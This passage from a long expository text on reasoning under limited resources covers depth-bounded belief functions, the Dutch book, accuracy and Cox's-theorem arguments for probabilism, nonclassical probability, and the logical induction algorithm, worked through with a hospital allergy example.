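But the agent's beliefs become less useful if it gets more time. With consistent beliefs, going deeper only adds correct conclusions. Here, it takes the agent from sensible answers to believing everything, as happens at some depth with every classically inconsistent set of beliefs. A new report has the same effect. If a doctor records that the patient is allergic, the agent can infer X and not-X at depth 0, and it loses its answer about the floor along with the rest. So such an agent needs a plan for contradictions before it finds one. It could treat a contradiction at depth k + 1 as a reason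 to repair its beliefs, and use its depth-k conclusions in the meantime.

### Depth-bounded belief functions

Baldi and Hosni extend the idea to degrees of belief. A coherent agent has to give credence 1 to every logical truth, but their agent only has to do so for those it can prove at its own depth, provided it chooses its suppositions well. (Logical induction is a different approach to statements that an agent has yet to prove.)

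The agent first divides a total weight of 1 among its pieces of information. When it splits a piece into two cases, it divides that piece's weight between them. Its belief in A at depth k, written B_k(A), is the total weight of the consistent cases from which A follows at depth 0. The plausibility of A is the total weight of the cases from which not-A does not follow at depth 0.

Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The agent gives weight 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "yellow or green".

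| Statement | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At depth 0, the agent's beliefs in yellow and green add up to 0, while its belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3. These numbers violate the third probability axiom, but they distinguish ignorance from known odds. The agent gives yellow a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3 because it has no information about yellow in particular. At depth 1, it supposes that the ball is yellow and then that it is not, and by symmetry divides the 2/3 equally between yellow and green. Its beliefs are now coherent, but they no longer distinguish the proportion of red balls, which it knew, from the other two, which it guessed. Baldi and Hosni note that other divisions are possible.

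The wording of a statement can affect the results. Baldi and Hosni express that a red ball has no other colour as "if red, then not green and not yellow". In that form, "not red" does not follow from "yellow or green" at depth 0, so red has a plausibility of 1. If they had written "if red, then not (yellow or green)", "not red" would have followed and the plausibility of red would have been 1/3.

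In the hospital example, an agent that has only the two prescribing rules gives "X or Y" a belief of 0 at depth 0 and 1 at depth 1, however it divides the weight between "allergic" and "not allergic". When the conflicting reports arrive, the agent can put the two sides in separate cases, each with the prescribing rules and the fact that the ward is on the third floor. If each report is right 80% of the time, as estimated earlier, the "allergic" case gets a weight of about 0.94 and the "not allergic" case about 0.06. At depth 0, the agent then has a belief of 0.94 in X, 0.06 in Y, and 1 in both "X or Y" and the ward being on the third floor. It gives diabetes a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, which correctly represents its ignorance.

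These answers are close to the nurse's and, unlike those from database repairs, reflect the number of reports. But they depend mostly on the 80% estimate and on someone having separated the conflicting reports. Limiting the depth accounts only for how the agent handles diabetes, to which an ordinary probability function would have had to assign a number.

Baldi and Hosni prove that a suitable sequence of these belief functions reaches any given probability function. If the number of atoms is finite, the depth needed is at most that number. They also show that, for a fixed depth, an agent can check in polynomial time whether some belief function fits a list of numerical constraints, such as "the belief in A is at most twice the belief in B". The corresponding problem for probabilities is NP-complete. To get the polynomial-time result, they relax the constraints slightly, restrict suppositions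 to parts of the original sentences, and require the same suppositions for every piece of information. The number of arrangements to check can still grow quickly with depth. With 100 such parts, the upper bound is 100 at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and 10¹⁴ at depth 3.

The definitions also assume that the agent's information contains no deep contradictions, which are cases that are inconsistent but yield no contradiction at depth 0. The hospital's two guidelines break this assumption. At depth 0, the agent can give them a weight of 1. At depth 1, both cases are contradictory and must have weight 0, but their weights must also add up to 1, so no belief function exists. Baldi and Hosni exclude deep contradictions because they would complicate the definitions. But to be sure that its information contains none, the agent would have to test it fully for consistency, which is the computation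 that limiting its depth was meant to avoid.

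## Why rational belief is said to require probability, and what the arguments assume

At depth 0, the agent in Baldi and Hosni's urn example violates the third probability axiom. Probabilists, who include many philosophers and statisticians, hold that an agent is irrational if its credences violate the axioms. If they are right, a resource-bounded agent will often be irrational through no fault of its own. Their three main arguments are based on betting losses, accuracy, and the conditions that any numerical measure of belief should meet.

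### Betting losses

The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a credence as a betting price. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in p regards 0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if p is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell the bet at that price.

Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.6 in not-p. It will then pay 1.20 for the two bets together. Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so the bets return 1 and the agent loses 0.20 whatever happens. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair individually but that together are certain to lose it money. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's credences are incoherent.

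An agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but many probabilists think the problem is the credences themselves. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) describes one reading on which the credences commit the agent to accepting a set of bets that it can also see it should reject.

But the agent has to accept the set only if it prices the bets separately and adds up the prices. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has proposed a decision rule for incoherent credences that avoids all Dutch books, provided the credences meet some weaker conditions. With a rule of this kind, the agent considers the total payoff. The two bets together always pay 1, so the pair is worth 1, and an agent that has paid 0.60 for the first bet will pay only 0.40 for the second. The agent keeps its credence of 0.6 in not-p, but what it will pay for a bet on not-p now depends on its other bets, which makes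 it less clear what the credence measures.

### Accuracy

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce published an argument for coherence that does not involve money. In its simplest version, a credence's error is its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, and from 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p have a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether p is true or false. Credences of 0.5 in each have a total error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way, so they are certain to be more accurate.

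A diagram shows why this happens, with credence in p on one axis and credence in not-p on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends than (0.6, 0.6) is. The same reasoning works for any incoherent credences in a finite number of statements.

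The argument shows that credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p are faulty, but not which credences the agent should adopt instead. Only coherent credences in p between about 0.49 and 0.51 are certain to be more accurate. An agent with strong evidence for p should probably move to something like 0.9 and 0.1, even though its error will be much larger than before if p is false.

The argument also depends on how we measure error. If we use plain distance instead of squared distance, both pairs of credences have an error of 1 and neither is better. Probabilists reject plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. An agent that is 70% confident of p would expect the smallest error from a credence of 1 under plain distance, but from 0.7 under squared error. This is a good reason to prefer squared error, but the calculation weights the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3, so it already treats the agent's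 confidence as a probability.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from simple conditions on belief. Write Bel(V | U) for the strength of an agent's belief in V, given U. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, a paper first published in 1999, sets out Cox's two main assumptions:

- The belief in not-V given U depends only on the belief in V given U. There is therefore a function S such that Bel(not-V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)).
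- The belief in "V and V′" given U depends only on the belief in V given U and the belief in V′ given both V and U. There is therefore a function F such that Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

For probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox also assumed that S and F are smooth. He concluded that any measure of belief that meets these conditions can be turned into a probability function by relabelling its values.

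His proof requires that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all numbers x, y and z. Halpern showed that this equation can fail when there are finitely many possibilities. His example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three, each with a weight. The table gives the relative weights within each group and the agent's beliefs about them.

| Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two, given all three | First outcome, given all three |
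|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | Slightly less than 3/19 |

In the first three rows, the last number is the product of the two before it. In the fourth row, Halpern moves a tiny amount of weight from the first outcome to the second when the agent considers all three outcomes.

The second row gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, so by the fourth row, F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) is slightly less than 3/19. The first row gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, so by the third row, F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) is exactly 3/19. Cox requires these two values to be equal, so no function F that fits these beliefs can meet his requirement. Multiplication does meet it, so no relabelling can turn the beliefs into probabilities, even though Halpern found smooth functions S and F that fit them.

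For any fixed information U, the beliefs in Halpern's counterexample obey the three axioms of probability. They violate only the formula for conditional credence, so the problem arises when the agent learns something.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern lists extra assumptions that make the theorem hold. One requires the agent's degrees of belief to come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, which is impossible with finitely many possibilities. Another applies the same F and S to a large family of problems. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) similarly uses one measure of belief for all problems and an infinite supply of atoms. Halpern accepts that a single measure suits Cox's outlook, but he points out that every version of the theorem he knows of excludes agents with finitely many levels of belief, such as a program that stores each belief in one byte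 and so has only 256 levels.

Halpern also considers it a strong assumption that beliefs are numbers, because this makes any two beliefs comparable. With a single number for each belief, the hospital agent cannot distinguish conflict from ignorance. If it has two good reports on each side of the allergy question and no information about diabetes, it might want to give "allergic" and "not allergic" the same high value, and "diabetes" and "no diabetes" the same low value. S would then have to leave both values unchanged. But S must be a decreasing function, because the more an agent believes a statement, the less it should believe the statement's negation, so S can leave at most one value unchanged. Cox's assumptions therefore force the agent to give all four statements the same value.

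Mark Colyvan objects in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that the theorem assumes classical logic, in which "p or not-p" always holds, so it shows nothing about subjects where that principle fails. Vague subjects may be an example, since someone who knows a woman's exact height might have little confidence either that she is tall or that she is not. Colyvan gives more examples of uncertainty he considers non-probabilistic in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?* (2008). His objection defeats the claim that probability is the only sensible way to represent uncertainty, but it gives no reason to avoid probability when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin.

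### Agents that do not know every logical truth

All three arguments also assume logical omniscience. Suppose an agent is checking a formula with 20 atoms, whose truth table has about a million lines. The formula is true on every line. The agent has checked half of them, found no exception, and has a credence of 0.9 in the formula. It will therefore sell, for 0.90, a bet that pays 1 if the formula is true. It is certain to lose 0.10 on this bet, so the agent is irrational by the standard of the Dutch book argument, despite its caution.

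In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the axioms should apply only to what the agent knows. If an agent knows that a statement is true, it must give it credence 1. If it knows that two statements cannot both be true, its credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of its credences in each. On this view, the bookmaker who profits from the half-checked formula wins because he knows more than the agent, like someone who bets on a race after hearing the result, and the agent's loss does not show that it is irrational. But an agent that knows that p and not-p cannot both be true is still irrational if it gives each a credence of 0.6.

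Hacking pointed out that someone can know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, because they have not put the two together. His standard therefore suits an active-logic agent, which has to draw each conclusion before it can use it. However, an agent that never checks anything can meet the standard easily, because it knows few logical relations between its beliefs. The betting standard in logical induction is also weaker than the classical one, but it still requires the agent to improve over time.

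More time would not remove every doubt about logic. Williams's *Rational Illogicality* begins with the liar paradox, where someone can follow every step of the argument to a contradiction and still not know which step to reject. Williams develops an alternative, doxastic probabilism, which gives logic no special role. It requires an agent's credences to be coherent over the possibilities the agent leaves open, even if some of these are logically impossible.

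### Betting and accuracy in other logics

The Dutch book against credences of 0.6 in p and not-p works because exactly one of the two bets pays. In the logic LP, p can also be a glut, meaning both true and false, in which case not-p is a glut too. If the bookmaker pays out on every true statement, including those that are also false, both bets then pay.

| Value of p | Return on both bets | Profit after paying 1.20 | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.6 | Squared error of 0.5 and 0.5 |
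|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| False | 1 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Both | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agent no longer faces a certain loss, and credences of 0.5 are no longer certain to be more accurate. Its credences make sense if it gives a weight of 0.2 to the glut and 0.4 to each of the other cases, because each bet then pays with a probability of 0.6.

Once it is fixed what a bet pays for each truth value, the credences that avoid Dutch books are exactly the weighted averages of these payouts over the cases that the logic allows. The mathematician Jeff Paris proved this general result in 2001, and Williams extends it. Williams explains that accuracy leads to the same standard, because if credences are not averages of this kind, some other credences are certain to be more accurate.

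Paris also found a complete set of axioms for credences in logics such as LP. The axioms assign credence 1 to a statement that follows from everything and 0 to a statement that implies everything. A conclusion never gets less credence than a premise that entails it. They also require that Cr(A or B) + Cr(A and B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

The choice of logic therefore determines how an agent may divide its confidence between p and not-p.

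| Logic | Possible values of p | Cr(p) + Cr(not-p) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | True, False | Exactly 1 |
| K3, where a gap pays neither bet | True, False, Neither | At most 1 |
| LP, where a glut pays both bets | True, False, Both | At least 1 |
| FDE, with both of these rules | True, False, Both, Neither | Anything from 0 to 2 |

In FDE, avoiding a Dutch book does not restrict an agent's credences in p and not-p. The agent still cannot have more credence in p than in "p or q", because p entails "p or q".

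Even the beliefs about the urn can pass a test of this kind. Suppose a bet on a statement pays only if the facts settle that the statement is true, and the facts can settle "yellow or green" without settling which. Williams reports that the permitted credences are then the Dempster–Shafer belief functions, a generalisation of probability functions. The agent's depth-0 beliefs, with 0 for yellow, 0 for green and 2/3 for "yellow or green", are one such function.

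The betting and accuracy arguments therefore support the classical axioms only when truth values are classical, as they are for whether the hospital's patient is allergic. A skin test would settle which of the two bets pays, so the agent's credences in "allergic" and "not allergic" should add up to 1 however much the reports conflict. LP's payouts make sense for bets on what the records contain, since the records can include both a report of an allergy and a denial. But the agent could describe such records with two ordinary statements, "some report states that she is allergic" and "some report denies it", and assign classical probabilities to both.

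Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that a Dutch book in a non-classical logic reveals any irrationality. Suppose a bet pays 12 if a statement is true, 6 if it is half true and nothing if it is false. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in the statement is supposed to regard 4 as a fair price. A price is normally fair if the expected profit is zero, but calculating that profit requires a probability for each of the three truth values, which the single number 1/3 does not provide. Gil Sanchez and colleagues therefore propose giving every statement a separate credence for each truth value. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, review related systems with four-part probabilities and develop one with six-part probabilities.

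Updating also becomes stranger. Suppose an agent is certain that "she is tall" is half true, and so has a credence of 0.5 in it. Under Williams's proposed learning rule, the agent's credence stays at 0.5 even after it learns that she is tall.

### The cost of coherence

An agent that accepts the classical axioms still has to make its credences obey them. Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any probability function fits a given list of credences. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as consistency checking, which is a special case.

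The problem is in NP, which is more surprising, because a probability function for n atoms gives a weight to each of 2ⁿ valuations. But if a list of m credences is coherent, some probability function that fits it gives positive weight to at most m + 1 valuations. Someone can therefore prove that 100 credences are coherent by listing at most 101 valuations and their weights. A program can check such a list quickly, though finding one is hard.

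An agent could avoid this problem by storing a Bayesian network instead of a list of credences. The network defines a probability function, so the credences it gives are automatically coherent, but computing a particular statement's probability can be hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is because a network can represent each atom of a formula as an independent coin toss and use further nodes to calculate whether the tosses make the formula true. The formula's probability is then above 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

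Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Suppose a formula has 40 atoms, each set true or false by a fair coin toss, and only one valuation makes the formula true. Its probability is about one in a trillion, so an agent that estimates this by simulating the tosses will almost certainly get 0. The numerical error is tiny, but the agent has judged a possible statement impossible. Inference is much easier in sparsely connected networks, as Millgram argued in reply to Harman.

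### Degrees of incoherence

If an agent cannot be fully coherent, it would help to know whether a small incoherence is better than a large one. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by the guaranteed loss that a bookmaker can impose on the agent, relative to the size of the bets. Without this scaling, a bookmaker could make any incoherence look worse by raising the stakes. An agent with credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p loses 0.20 on two bets with a prize of 1 each, or 0.10 per unit of prize money, while one with credences of 0.9 in each loses 0.40 per unit.

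Another measure of incoherence is the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. In the diagram of credences in p and not-p, (0.6, 0.6) is about 0.14 from the coherent line and (0.9, 0.9) is about 0.57 from it. By both measures, the second agent is four times as incoherent as the first, though the measures can give different results in more complicated cases.

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that agents can benefit from becoming more coherent even if they never become fully coherent. If an agent moves from credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p to 0.55 in each, its guaranteed loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and its squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not p is true.

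But becoming less incoherent does not always help. If the agent moves instead to 0.1 in p and 0.95 in not-p, its guaranteed loss falls to 0.05, but if p is true, its squared error rises to about 1.71. Staffel and Glauber De Bona showed that the agent can be certain of improving if it moves in the right direction, for example straight towards the nearest coherent credences when error is squared error.

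Finding that direction may require as much computation as achieving coherence. An agent can easily correct its credences in p and not-p by themselves, but the correction can make them incoherent with its other credences. For example, if the agent lowers its credence in p from 0.6 to 0.5 but has a credence of 0.58 in "p and r", it is now more confident in "p and r" than in p. Staffel's argument gives a resource-bounded agent a reason to value partial coherence, but not a way to achieve it with little computation.

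### The hospital example with probabilities

Suppose that one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, each report is right 80% of the time, and the reports are independent once we know whether the patient is allergic. As in the calculation for Cyc, the four reports together multiply the odds of an allergy by 16. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a credence of 16/25, or 0.64. The earlier figure of about 0.94 was higher because it started from a credence of 0.5.

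| Question | Credence |
|---|---|
| Is she allergic? | 0.64 |
| Does she get X? | At least 0.64 |
| Does she get Y? | At least 0.36 |
| Does she get X or Y? | 1 |
| Is the ward on the third floor? | 1 |
| Does she have diabetes? | The file does not determine it |

The agent is certain of the floor and of the two prescribing rules, so it is also certain of "X or Y". The credences in X and Y are minimums, because the file does not rule out other reasons for giving either drug. To assign a credence to diabetes, the agent needs other information, such as how common the disease is among the hospital's patients.

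These answers are closer to the nurse's than those from four-valued logic or repairs, but they depend heavily on assuming that the reports are independent. Suppose there is some chance that the second and third reports of an allergy are copies of the first, and that otherwise all the reports are independent.

| Chance of copying | Credence that she is allergic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
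| 50% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

With a 10% chance of copying, three matching reports have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 0.54, if she is allergic, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 0.027, if she is not. The three reports therefore multiply the odds that she is allergic by about 20, instead of the 4³ = 64 if they were independent. Copying makes this difference because three independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake, while one mistake copied twice is much more likely. If the second and third reports are certainly copies, the three count as one, and the denial cancels it out.

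The agent can make this correction only if someone included the possibility of copying in its model. Conditionalising on the four reports will never add that possibility. Pei Wang, who designed NARS, makes a related criticism of Bayesian updating.

The choice of drug depends much less on these details. Suppose Y contains penicillin, and that giving it to an allergic patient is 100 times as harmful as giving X to a patient who is not allergic. X has the lower expected harm whenever the credence in an allergy is above 1/101, or about 0.01. All the credences in the table are at least ten times that, so the agent should choose X even if it does not know whether the reports were copied.

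## Logical induction and an agent's trust in its own reasoning

An agent that has checked half the lines of a formula's truth table needs some credence in the formula. Hacking's standard permits any credence that fits what the agent already knows. If the formula has been true on every line so far, the agent may give it 0.9 or 0.01, because nothing it knows rules out either number. The standard does not include a method for guessing well before the agent has a proof.

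Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a known calculation. Someone who has a program for computing π may still not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Resolving this uncertainty takes more calculation, rather than an observation such as looking at a tossed coin. The probability axioms rule out logical uncertainty because they require logical omniscience, which means being certain of everything that follows logically from what one already knows.

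*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for an agent's credences in unproved sentences and describes an algorithm that meets it. The paper treats the credences as market prices and requires that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited money from them.

### Sentences as shares

On each day n, the agent has a finite list Dₙ of sentences that a slow but reliable procedure has proved so far. For example, Dₙ might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent also sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so its price is the agent's credence in φ.

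A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. Its strategy for day n can use all prices up to and including that day's, and the time needed to work out that strategy must grow no faster than a polynomial in n.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so a trader's success cannot depend only on the shares that pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value its shares on every valuation that makes all of Dₙ true. Call these the plausible valuations on day n. On a valuation W, the trader's profit by day n is

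Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)), added up over all sentences φ and all days i up to n.

Here Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative, and W(φ) is 1 or 0. The trader exploits the market if its profits, over all days and all plausible valuations, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

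Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent 4.50, and on some plausible valuations its shares are worthless. From day 10, every share is worth 1 on every plausible valuation, so the trader's profit is 5 on day 10 and 50 on day 100. The trader never risks more than 4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

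A trader can also profit without learning which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but settles neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares in φ at 0.20 and ten in ψ at 0.30 spends 5. Once the disjunction is on the list, the shares are together worth at least 10 on every plausible valuation.

The criterion is weaker than the standard ban on Dutch books because it rules out only opponents that can find their bets in polynomial time and whose winnings grow without limit. The agent that sold a bet on the half-checked formula lost 0.10 once. It would violate the criterion only if it kept making such mistakes and an efficient program could exploit them.

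### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and then chooses prices from which they cannot profit. Each day it does the following.

1. **List the traders.** No program can determine in every case whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader number k enters the market on day k.
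2. **Cap their budgets.** The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shrinks any trade that could take a copy over its budget. Suppose a copy with a budget of 2 could already have lost 1.50, and its next trade could lose another 2 on the same valuation. The algorithm cuts that trade to a quarter of its size, so that it can lose only 0.50.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds all the copies' trades together, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader 3 with a budget of 5, for instance, has a weight of 1/256. The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.
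4. **Find the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. If small changes in price cause only small changes in the trades, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it cannot profit whichever sentences are true.

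Suppose two traders bet on one sentence. At a price of p, the first would buy 0.8 − p shares and has a weight of 3/4, and the second would buy 0.4 − p and has a weight of 1/4. Together they would buy 0.75 × (0.8 − p) + 0.25 × (0.4 − p) = 0.7 − p shares, so the price settles at 0.70, where the first trader's weighted purchase matches the second's weighted sale. If the sentence is later proved, the first trader gains what the second loses.

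The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. These gains total at most 1. The combined trader therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

Without the restriction to gradual changes, there might be no such prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50, and a trader might buy one share at any price below 0.50 and sell one share otherwise. This trader would trade at every price. If its orders had to change gradually with the price, there would be a price at which it neither bought nor sold.

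### Distant digits of π

Let sₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position A(n, n) is a 7", where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function and positions count from the decimal point. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, where π has the digits 1, 6 and 5. The fourth position is a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each sₙ is easy to write down, and a long enough calculation would settle it, but for larger n nobody will ever do that calculation.

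A sensible credence in sₙ for large n is 0.10, because there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour any of them. A logical inductor's credence in sₙ on day n approaches 0.10 as n grows if 7 appears a tenth of the time in these positions and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where it is more or less common. Nobody has proved that π's digits meet this condition, though they appear to.

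Suppose instead that the price kept returning to 0.06. A trader could buy a share whenever this happened, and wait until the digit was known before buying another. Every hundred shares would cost 6 and pay about 10, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. If the price kept returning to 0.15, a trader could sell a hundred shares for 15 and pay out about 10. Both strategies would exploit the market, so neither price can keep recurring.

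This argument depends on the trader being able to wait indefinitely for its profit. It might have to wait longer than the age of the universe for one digit, but under the criterion a profit counts in full however late it arrives. So the theorem does not give a day by which the credences will be close to 0.10.

### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the other properties of a logical inductor in much the same way, by showing that a trader could exploit the market if the credences lacked any one of them.

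The credence in each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the credence kept falling below 0.40 and rising back above 0.60, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, earning at least 0.20 per share each time.

The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose arithmetic proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, but their prices settle at 0.30 and 0.40 while the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 0.80. A trader could sell a share in the disjunction for 0.80 and buy a share in each of φ and ψ for a total of 0.70. The two shares pay exactly what the trader owes on the disjunction, so the trader earns 0.10 each day it makes this trade. In the limit, theorems have credence 1, contradictions have credence 0, and sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes have credences strictly between 0 and 1.

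An agent could reach these correct limits for theorems just by giving every sentence credence 0 until its proof arrives. A logical inductor also has to learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if proving φ₁ takes 10 days, φ₂ takes 100 and φ₃ takes 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

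The agent can learn how sentences are related before it learns which of them are true. Suppose that for each input n, one can prove in arithmetic that a slow program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 or 2. The agent will learn to assign the sentences "the output for input n is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" credences that add up to about 1 by day n, even though running the program might take millions of days.

The credences are also calibrated, in a limited sense. If the agent goes through a sequence of sentences that arithmetic can settle, and gives infinitely many of them a credence of about 0.80 as they come up, then the proportion of those that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. But it may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each group is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether a distant digit of π, different for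 each group, is even. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is reasonable. If only the fourth group is true, 90% of the sentences are true after four groups and 9% after five. The agent looks badly calibrated at both points, even though it had no way to do better.

### Incoherence at every finite time

The logical induction algorithm guarantees coherence only in the limit. On any given day, it gives a credence above 0 to only finitely many sentences. For some sentences p, both p and not-p therefore have credence 0, which leaves the agent open to a Dutch book. No efficient trader can keep profiting from this forever, because once a trader has entered the market, the algorithm takes that trader's orders into account when it sets prices.

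An agent's credences can also be incoherent for sentences it has considered. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an agent that on day 17 has a credence of 0.01 in ψ and 0.12 in "φ and ψ", because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these sentences. The usual formula would give a conditional credence of 12 for φ given ψ, so they cap the result at 1. They also prove that changing all the credences on finitely many days doesn't affect whether an agent meets the logical induction criterion, so an agent could give every sentence credence 0 on day 23 and still meet it.

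The logical induction criterion cannot determine whether today's credences are reasonable. It replaces a requirement that no resource-bounded agent can ever meet, but an agent can satisfy it in the long run while having unreasonable credences on every day that anyone will see. The theorems are more informative about how the algorithm corrects its credences over time than about any particular answer it gives.

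A logical inductor also needs a consistent source of theorems. If the hospital put both "she is allergic" and "she is not allergic" on the list of proved sentences, no valuation would make the whole list true. From then on, there would be no plausible valuation on which a trader could profit, so no trader could exploit any prices. Any agent would then meet the criterion, even one with a credence of 1 that the patient has diabetes, much as any sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic (explosion).

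The hospital would therefore have to enter "the first report states that she is allergic" instead. If skin tests later settled the question for a long series of patients, the agent could learn how often patients with three reports for an allergy and one against are really allergic. That frequency would reflect any copying between reports, so no one would have to model the copying. But learning it might take more patients than the hospital will ever have.

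### Time, cost and action

Even a faster algorithm would lack some time bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, no program can calculate how long the credences in provable sentences take to get close to 1.

Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the credence stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day after the named day on which the credence differs from 1 by more than that margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its credence has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would decide every question of provability in arithmetic, which no program can do.

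The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds prices by brute-force search, and it has to compare the traders' holdings on every relevant valuation. The number of valuations can double with each new sentence. Restricting the traders to, for example, n² steps would give a faster agent that misses more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is impractical, and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, and no computer can run it. But its approach of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in machine learning.

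This is a fair defence of logical induction as a theory. The theory shows that one computable agent can have all these properties at once, which was not obvious. It is less useful to an engineer, because an approximation that runs in reasonable time may lose any of the properties, and the theorems do not indicate which ones.

Another limitation concerns general statements. If a program outputs 0 for every input but arithmetic cannot prove this, a logical inductor will learn to expect 0 each time. But its credence in "the output is always 0" will not converge to 1, however many cases it sees. Some philosophers think that a good reasoner should approach certainty here, but no computable method can do this and also have coherent limits.

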